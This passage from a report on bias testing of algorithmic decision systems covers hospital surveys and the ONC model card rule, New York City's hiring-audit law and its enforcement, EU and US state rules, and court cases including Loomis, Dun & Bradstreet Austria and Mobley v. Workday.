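| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored all or most models after introducing them | not asked | 58% |

Chang and colleagues also report that 74% of these hospitals tested for bias in 2024, including those that tested only a few of their models. Another 21% did not know, which leaves about 5% that reported no testing. The share that tested barely changed from 2023, but more of the hospitals that test now test most of their models. The 2024 figures imply that about 40% of all US hospitals used predictive models and tested most of them for bias, while about 31% used them but either did not test most of them or did not know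 whether they had.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and found that 52.9% of hospitals tested most of their models for bias. This figure is probably lower because the paper also counted hospitals whose models are not part of their electronic records. About a third of the hospitals did none of the three checks (accuracy, bias and later monitoring) on most of their models.

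All these figures may be too favourable. In 2024, 51% of hospitals answered, down from 58% the year before. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hospitals that did not answer were more often small, rural and independent. The analyses give extra weight to respondents that resemble the missing hospitals, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this corrects only for characteristics they could measure. If hospitals that neglect testing are less likely to answer surveys about it, the true rates are lower.

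Each hospital also decides what counts as a test. Its answers do not show which groups it compared, what measure it used, or whether it changed anything afterwards. A hospital that used the cost-prediction tool Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have compared predicted and actual costs by race, found nothing wrong, and truthfully reported that it had tested for bias.

Smaller and poorer hospitals have the most difficulty checking the predictive models they use. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a larger system used such models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Chang and colleagues found that hospitals in a system were also more likely to test for bias. Nong told the University of Minnesota that many well-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while hospitals with fewer resources buy ready-made products that may not suit the people they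 treat.

Some hospitals don't have enough patients to test a system for bias usefully. Suppose a sepsis alert detects 80% of cases in one group and 70% in another. An auditor would need about 290 sepsis patients in each group to detect that gap reliably, by the standard formula for comparing two rates. Half of critical access hospitals, which are remote and have fewer than 25 beds, used predictive models in 2024. Such a hospital could take years to see that many cases, so it would have to pool records with other hospitals or rely on the developer's tests.

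Some hospitals do not know who developed the models they use, so they can hardly ask the developer how those models were tested. Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals unsure of where their models came from rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. An increase that large in one year may partly reflect a change in who answered the survey or how they read the question.

Hospitals are adopting generative AI, which produces text such as draft notes and messages, before routine testing is in place. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals had a language model in their electronic records in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add one within a year. The survey's questions about testing covered only predictive models. The published percentages imply that about 44% of hospitals using both kinds of system had not tested most of their predictive models for bias.

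### What developers have to disclose

A hospital that cannot test a model can at least ask how its developer tested it. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, including its intended patients, its training data, and how well and how fairly it performs. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in these record systems. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures, known as model cards, to nutrition labels.

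The requirement for model cards ends on 28 December 2026. In October, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued a final rule that removes it, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The proposed version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have dropped 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health IT. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule drops 14. ONC abandoned many of its proposed cuts but still removed the model card requirement.

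Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) sets out ONC's reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. ONC expects the whole package of changes to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers are the committees that buy and supervise a hospital's software. That objection is persuasive, because a description of training data helps a committee choose between two products even if it is of little use to a doctor on a night shift.

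From the end of December, a hospital that wants this information will have to negotiate for it in its contract with the developer. Since May 2025, the discrimination rule has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. That is harder if the developer doesn't have to reveal the inputs.

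The FDA reviews only tools that count as medical devices, and many decision-support tools do not. It publishes a summary of the evidence for each tool it authorises, but the summary seldom gives results by group. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 AI devices authorised up to 2023 and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. In 2025, Daniel Windecker and colleagues reported on 903 devices, of which 505 had a published clinical performance study. Of these, 29% gave data by sex and 23% addressed age groups. A hospital choosing a device sees only the summary, though the manufacturer may have shown the FDA more.

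A public body can learn a lot about a system by keeping its own records. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they reversed more than half of the AI's decisions to withhold approval. Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors within three months. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The approval totals measure error, not bias, but Medicare could use the same records to compare how often clinicians reversed the AI for different groups of patients.

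### Courts and public agencies

Courts in nearly every American state use some kind of pretrial tool to help judges decide whom to release before trial. No one keeps a national count of the courts that use risk scores, or of those that have tested the scores for bias on their own defendants, because individual counties often choose the tool, set the thresholds and decide whether to check the results.

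Local testing matters because a tool developed in one place can misjudge people in another. If a county's police make more arrests for minor offences, or its courts send reminders that bring more defendants back for trial, the same score will correspond to a different risk there. To test for bias, a county also has to compare scores with later outcomes for each group. Journalists at ProPublica, working outside the court system, made the best-known comparison of this kind using scores from Broward County.

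Institutions test their systems more regularly where a law requires it. A 2019 California law requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and to publish information about them. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Justice Department to review the risk tool used in federal prisons every year and to look for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. The department's 2021 review compared predictions with outcomes by group and found that some scores overpredicted reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, while some scores for violent reoffending underpredicted it. The outcomes were recorded offences, so they may contain label bias.

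Lawyers and judges have also taken up generative AI, but nobody appears to have counted how many courts or law firms test it for bias. In surveys by the American Bar Association, the share of lawyers who used AI tools rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. A UNESCO survey of 563 people who work in justice systems in 96 countries, published in 2024, found that 44% had used AI at work, while only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. Both surveys are now old for a technology that changes so quickly. There is reason to test for bias, because an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues found that one model's legal advice varied with signs of the user's race.

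Other public bodies often lack even a list of the systems they use. The New York State comptroller, who audits public agencies, criticised New York City's oversight of its own AI in 2023, after sampling agencies that included the police and the children's services department, and reviewed it again in 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out the earlier recommendations. The city still has no complete inventory of AI tools, relies on agencies to report their own, and conducts some risk assessments voluntarily. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

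### New York City's audit law for employers

New York City regulates private employers more strictly than its own agencies. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The notice to candidates must explain how to request an alternative process, although employers do not have to provide one.

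The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means. If the sales company's recruiters say they treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors, the company may not need an audit. The employer makes the initial judgement, and outsiders can rarely check it.

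The audit consists of selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. If a tool produces a score instead of a decision, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. That share can be very different from the share the employer selects. If a company interviews only the top tenth of scorers, men and women might score above the median at similar rates while very few women get interviews. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

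In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit made public between July 2023, when the city began to enforce the law, and early November 2024. The city keeps no register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applications. Some of that software makes no recommendations, and some of the companies may have no covered tool, so the 2% is not a compliance rate. Lucas Wright and colleagues had earlier searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18. They coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

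The audits that do exist are hard to interpret. Three-quarters of the reports used data on real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little real data. Some of the audits that used test data provide no information about the tool, because the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function or the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

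The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers and several jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the report. Reports by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. Pooling can hide large disparities in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics records, and readers of these audits usually cannot separate the pooled data.

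### Applicants who belong to no recorded group

Missing information about race or sex affects the published ratios more than any other fault. It was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several. The law requires an employer to report how many people it left out for this reason, so readers can work out how far off the ratio could be.

Suppose n members of a group have stated their sex, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants did not answer. If all x belong to that group, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

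s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The sales company's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the published ratio for women is 0.8. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If it selected them all, the women's rate is 90 of 150, or 60%, which is higher than the men's 50%.

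Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8 in the unlikely worst case that everyone who did not answer belonged to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that these people had the same mix of groups as those who did answer, the share fell to 28%.

Even as published, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, and none of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. Some may be due to chance, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and those for small groups vary a great deal. Still, the finding conflicts with how some companies described their results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that biases did not influence its screening, although the public version did not state how many applicants were in each group.

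### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement system ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

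The department acts mainly on complaints, and these rarely reach it. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and operators misrouted 75% of them. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt mention one caller who was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

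The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violators without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

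Those refusals matter because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. Reviewing such companies can uncover a bad audit, but not an employer that ignored the law altogether. The department therefore bases its confidence that violations are rare on the companies most likely to comply. Complaints cannot be relied on to expose the others, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but employers have little reason to fear them while the city does not look for violations.

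### Duties in Europe and other states

The written requirements of the European Union's AI Act go further. The Act classes systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the courts as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for possible bias, document how the system works, log its operation and provide for human oversight. In most cases the developer assesses its own compliance. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

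These duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. American states have also delayed or narrowed their laws.

| Law | What it requires on bias | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and courts | Data checks, documentation, oversight | Moved from August 2026 to December 2027 |
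| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The same | Moved to August 2028 |
| Colorado | Originally reasonable care and impact assessments; now mainly notices and explanations | Moved from February to June 2026, then replaced by a law for January 2027 |
| Illinois | No discriminatory effects in employment; notice to workers | In force since January 2026 |
| California employment rules | Records kept for four years; bias testing can count as evidence | In force since October 2025 |
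| Texas | No intentional discrimination; a disparate impact alone does not prove intent | In force since January 2026 |

None of the four state measures requires employers to publish a bias audit, so New York City's flawed collection remains the main public source of audit results in the United States. States may hesitate to go further because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

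Existing audit rules also require few of the available technical tools. Local Law 144 requires counts of outcomes, but auditors don't have to find out what inside a system caused a disparity or trace it to the training data. An employer can therefore comply without anyone running SHAP, a steering audit or an influence function.

### Why so few organisations look

Organisations most readily give cost as the reason, as ONC did for the model cards and the city did for its enforcement. A proper test needs staff who can extract the data, choose a measure and interpret the result, and an independent hospital may have none. Even Amsterdam's long and expensive project could not rule out discrimination.

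Secrecy also makes checking these systems more expensive. Hospitals and employers usually buy their software, and the developer keeps the data and code that could show what caused a disparity. Large customers can insist on access in a contract, but small ones generally have to accept the standard terms.

Cost and secrecy don't fully explain the hospital figures, because they should hinder tests for accuracy about as much as tests for bias. Yet 71% of hospitals with predictive models tested most of them for accuracy, and only 57% did so for bias. A test for bias also needs reliable information about each person's group. Employers often lack it because applicants can decline to give their race or sex, and some companies prefer not to ask. Keeping this information private protects applicants from prejudiced recruiters, but it also makes it harder to show that a model is biased.

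Organisations also have less motive to check for bias than for accuracy. An inaccurate model wastes a hospital's money and its doctors' time, but a biased one may look accurate overall, and the people it harms may never find out. An organisation that discovers a disparity has also created evidence that someone could use against it in court. DLA Piper advises employers to consider a "privileged review" of their audits, run through lawyers so that the findings can stay confidential. That is sensible advice to a client, but it means that some of the most candid checks will never become public. A law that requires a test but no response to the result does little to strengthen the motive, because the employer pays for the test, bears the embarrassment and gains nothing by doing it well.

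### The cost of waiting

Delaying the use of these systems until better audits exist, as some people recommend, can also harm people. In a 2022 study of five hospitals, Roy Adams and colleagues followed patients with sepsis whom an alert had flagged. Those whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after adjustment for differences between the patients. The study was not a randomised trial, and doctors who responded quickly may have given better care in other ways. But if even part of the difference is due to the alert, a hospital that waits several years for a perfect bias test will lose patients it could have saved.

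Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of arrests in New York City to simulate letting an algorithm choose which defendants to release before trial. They estimated in 2017 that it could have cut the number held in jail by up to 42% without any increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The practical benefit would be smaller, because real judges would not follow an algorithm in every case. But leaving these decisions to judges alone preserves the errors they already make, and few courts measure the bias of their judges.

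The argument is weaker when nobody has checked that a system works. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested another widely used sepsis model at Michigan Medicine in 2021. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A hospital could have told these two products apart by testing them on its own records, but not by looking at their purpose or how many other hospitals had bought them. If those records included race and sex, the same test would also have shown whether the alerts missed one group more often.

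Statisticians have known how to count errors in this way for decades. A hospital can run a model for a few months without showing doctors the scores, and compare its predictions with what happens to each group of patients. An employer can compare a tool's recommendations with those of its recruiters before letting the tool reject anyone. Small organisations would need to pool their data to get reliable answers, and rare groups would still be hard to study. Most users, though, have yet to make this basic comparison, and waiting for better explanation tools would not make it for them.

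## What court cases and legal rights to an explanation have brought out

If an organisation has never compared how its system treats different groups, the people it rejects may try to find out through a lawsuit or a request for their data. How much they learn depends largely on whether the decision-maker is a public body or a private company, and on whether they live in Europe or the United States.

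### A secret risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A COMPAS assessment in his sentencing report rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

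Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. Northpointe treated the weighting as a trade secret. Loomis had received only the scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers on file, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong, and that the trial judge had given the scores little or no weight anyway.

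Loomis could therefore have found an error in his arrest count but not in the weight COMPAS gave it. The two sides disagreed even on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought being a man counted directly towards his risk, while the state thought the software compared each person with others of the same gender. The court did not establish which side was right, but it accepted that taking gender into account makes the predictions more accurate.

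Wisconsin judges may still consult COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Each report that contains a score must carry written warnings, including that the developer keeps the method secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. A judge cannot tell from the warnings how far to discount a particular score. The court cited ProPublica's analysis among those studies. Loomis could not have produced anything like it from his own file, because unequal error rates only show up across many defendants. He had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not rule on one. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

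### Teacher ratings that nobody could check

A federal judge in Texas was less willing to accept a secret score. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with SAS software that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. Each teacher's result was divided by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) to give an index, and an index below −2 meant the lowest of five ratings. A result of −3 with a standard error of 1.5 gives exactly −2, so a tiny mistake could change the rating. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

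The teachers' union asked for the algorithms and data behind the scores. The district did not have the code because SAS withheld it. Teachers got a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, and still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted it never checked the scores. It also would not promptly correct a known mistake, because that meant paying SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

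In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair chance to contest the loss of a government job. The judge relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who were fired over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. He did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, writing that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact.

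The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so the teachers could go to trial over whether they had a fair chance to check their scores for mistakes, but not over whether the scores measured good teaching. The two sides settled that October, before any trial, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The teachers won these terms without ever finding out how SAS reached their scores.

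The weight given to the score explains much of the difference between the two rulings. The trial judge who refused to resentence Loomis said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, whereas Houston's own policy listed low scores as a reason not to renew a contract. An organisation can therefore weaken a challenge by describing a score as one factor among several, and employers can avoid New York City's audit law in a similar way. Due process also binds only governments, so it does not protect people rejected by private companies.

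### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, private companies have to explain some automated decisions too. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and supplied a score that showed very good credit, which did not explain the refusal. It said that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

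An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

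The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the Vienna court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The judges held that this is a right to an explanation, in a form the person can understand, of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. She must be able to tell which of her data the company used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference between the score it had shown her and the one behind the refusal.

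A company that wants to protect a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The judges ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance, as Austrian law did by generally denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

This gives a rejected customer much more than Loomis received, but it is still poor evidence of bias. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how different data would have changed the result, can be accurate without revealing a bias. The expert's list of other people's scores would have been better evidence than such an explanation if it had also recorded their gender. Under the ruling, an authority or court can see such data even when the customer cannot, so a regulator can compare groups more easily than she can.

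The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, although the same court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender or other customer "draws strongly" on it. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, for example in hiring or public benefits, can ask the organisation that used it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the training data or results for other people.

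Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the rules that define these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. It did not formally postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but the right depends on a system being high-risk under those rules, so people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

### An algorithm in decisions about nursing care

Americans have no general right to an explanation from private companies, so some patients have turned to contract law. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, families of elderly patients are suing over nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for nursing care against the advice of the patients' doctors.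 UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let the breach of contract claims continue. The insurance documents said that physicians and clinical staff would make coverage decisions, so he could ask whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise without judging the algorithm itself. He made no finding about nH Predict's accuracy or how the company used it.

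The families' best-known allegation is that the tool has a 90% error rate, because patients who appealed usually won. Even if the figure is right, it covers only refusals that were appealed. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases. To measure the error rate across all refusals, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of them. The same sample could show whether mistakes fell more heavily on one group, though the lawsuit does not allege that they did.

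### What a discrimination claim has to prove

Discrimination law deals more directly with groups. To prove disparate treatment, an applicant can point to an explicit rule even if nobody meant any harm, so code that subtracts points for being a woman would be strong evidence. A penalty for career breaks would not normally count as disparate treatment unless someone chose it because of its effect on women. It is less clear how the law treats a language model that responds to names in a way nobody intended.

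A disparate impact claim needs more statistics. The table shows which technical evidence could support each part of a case. The last row applies to race and sex but not to age. In age cases, an employer has an easier defense, which is to show that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

| What the applicant must show | Evidence that could support it | What the applicant would need |
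|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment: the attribute itself counted against her | Code or settings that use it, internal messages, paired tests of the system in use | Company records, or permission to run tests |
| Disparate impact: a significant gap between groups | Selection rates with a test for chance | Logs of decisions, with each applicant's group |
| The particular practice responsible | Records of which software features were on, and what they recommended | Employer's and vendor's records |
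| That the practice caused the gap | Results with the feature on and off, or the same applicants scored again after a change | A working copy, or records from before and after |
| An equally effective alternative with less impact | Other models compared for accuracy and impact ratio | Training data and records of job performance |

SHAP is of limited use here because it does not show what would have happened under a different rule. An applicant does not have to trace the disparity to the training data, although doing so could help rebut a vendor that blames its customers' preferences. For race and sex, federal law also lets an applicant challenge a decision process as a whole if she shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

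### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case tests how much of this evidence applicants can get. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruiting software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with it and was rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights, but let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

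In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a collective. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), was preliminary and did not find that the software discriminates. She reasoned that whether it disadvantages older people is a question common to everyone it assessed. Workday argued that the effects could differ between employers, but she answered that statistics for the whole system can support a claim even if some employers show no disparity. The pymetrics records show a risk in relying on such statistics, since a healthy overall ratio hid large gaps in particular jobs. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's software connects to pymetrics. Workday's lawyer said at a hearing that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI.

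The case has shown that the vendor, Workday, stores the applications, can see which customers switched on its AI features, and can look up the grade, from "strong" to "low", that one of those features, Candidate Skills Match, gave an applicant. Workday's contracts bar it from opening applicants' confidential data except under a court order.

Applicants learn much less. In August 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out a tentative procedure to protect Workday's customer list. An applicant would name every employer she had applied to through Workday's software, and an outside administrator would check the names against a confidential list of employers that had used its AI features. If one matched, she could join the case. The lawyers would ask that employer only later whether the software had recommended her, and she would have to prove that it had not.

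Most rulings in 2026 have gone against Workday. In March, HR Dive reported, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under it, but in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 22 June she declined to dismiss claims under federal disability law and California's employment law. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) explains that applicants outside California can pursue claims under the state's law at this stage because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools there.

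On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI assessed the great majority of the 15,000, and that employers made the decisions. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from the lawsuit did not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

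If Workday has described the expert's work correctly, the plaintiffs still lack evidence of the disparity and its cause, two parts of the age claim, after more than three years. Lin suggested in 2025 that the parties could use graduation years as a proxy for age when looking for people to notify. An expert could try the same approach to estimate the disparity, though older people often leave those dates off their applications.

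Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This proves little either way, because most applications fail at any employer. Comparing age groups would be more useful. Suppose employers without the feature interview 20% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.9, while employers with it interview 20% and 12%, a ratio of 0.6. The feature would then be a plausible cause of the difference, provided the jobs and applicants were otherwise similar. Records from the same employers before and after they switched it on would be stronger evidence.

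### Federal enforcement of disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley's case in 2024, citing its guidance on how to check hiring software for adverse impact. It has since deleted that guidance, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close their remaining disparate impact cases within weeks, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes it funds. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and the planned withdrawal of the hiring guidelines followed in 2026.

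The administration's main argument, also made in that opinion, is that fear of liability pushes employers to hire by race. That risk is real if courts treat a ratio below 0.8 as proof, but a low ratio is only enough to start a case. Burrows, by contrast, values the doctrine as one of the few legal checks on automated hiring. AARP, which represents older Americans, has also defended it in the Workday case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. The constitutional objection is weaker for age claims, because the Constitution gives governments much more freedom to treat people differently by age than by race.

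Some states are making such claims easier to bring. Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The president's order also does not affect private lawsuits, since only Congress or the courts can change what the statutes allow. Applicants have mainly lost the EEOC's help as an investigator. The agency can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, but applicants acting alone usually have to persuade a judge first that they have a plausible case, which took Mobley well over a year.
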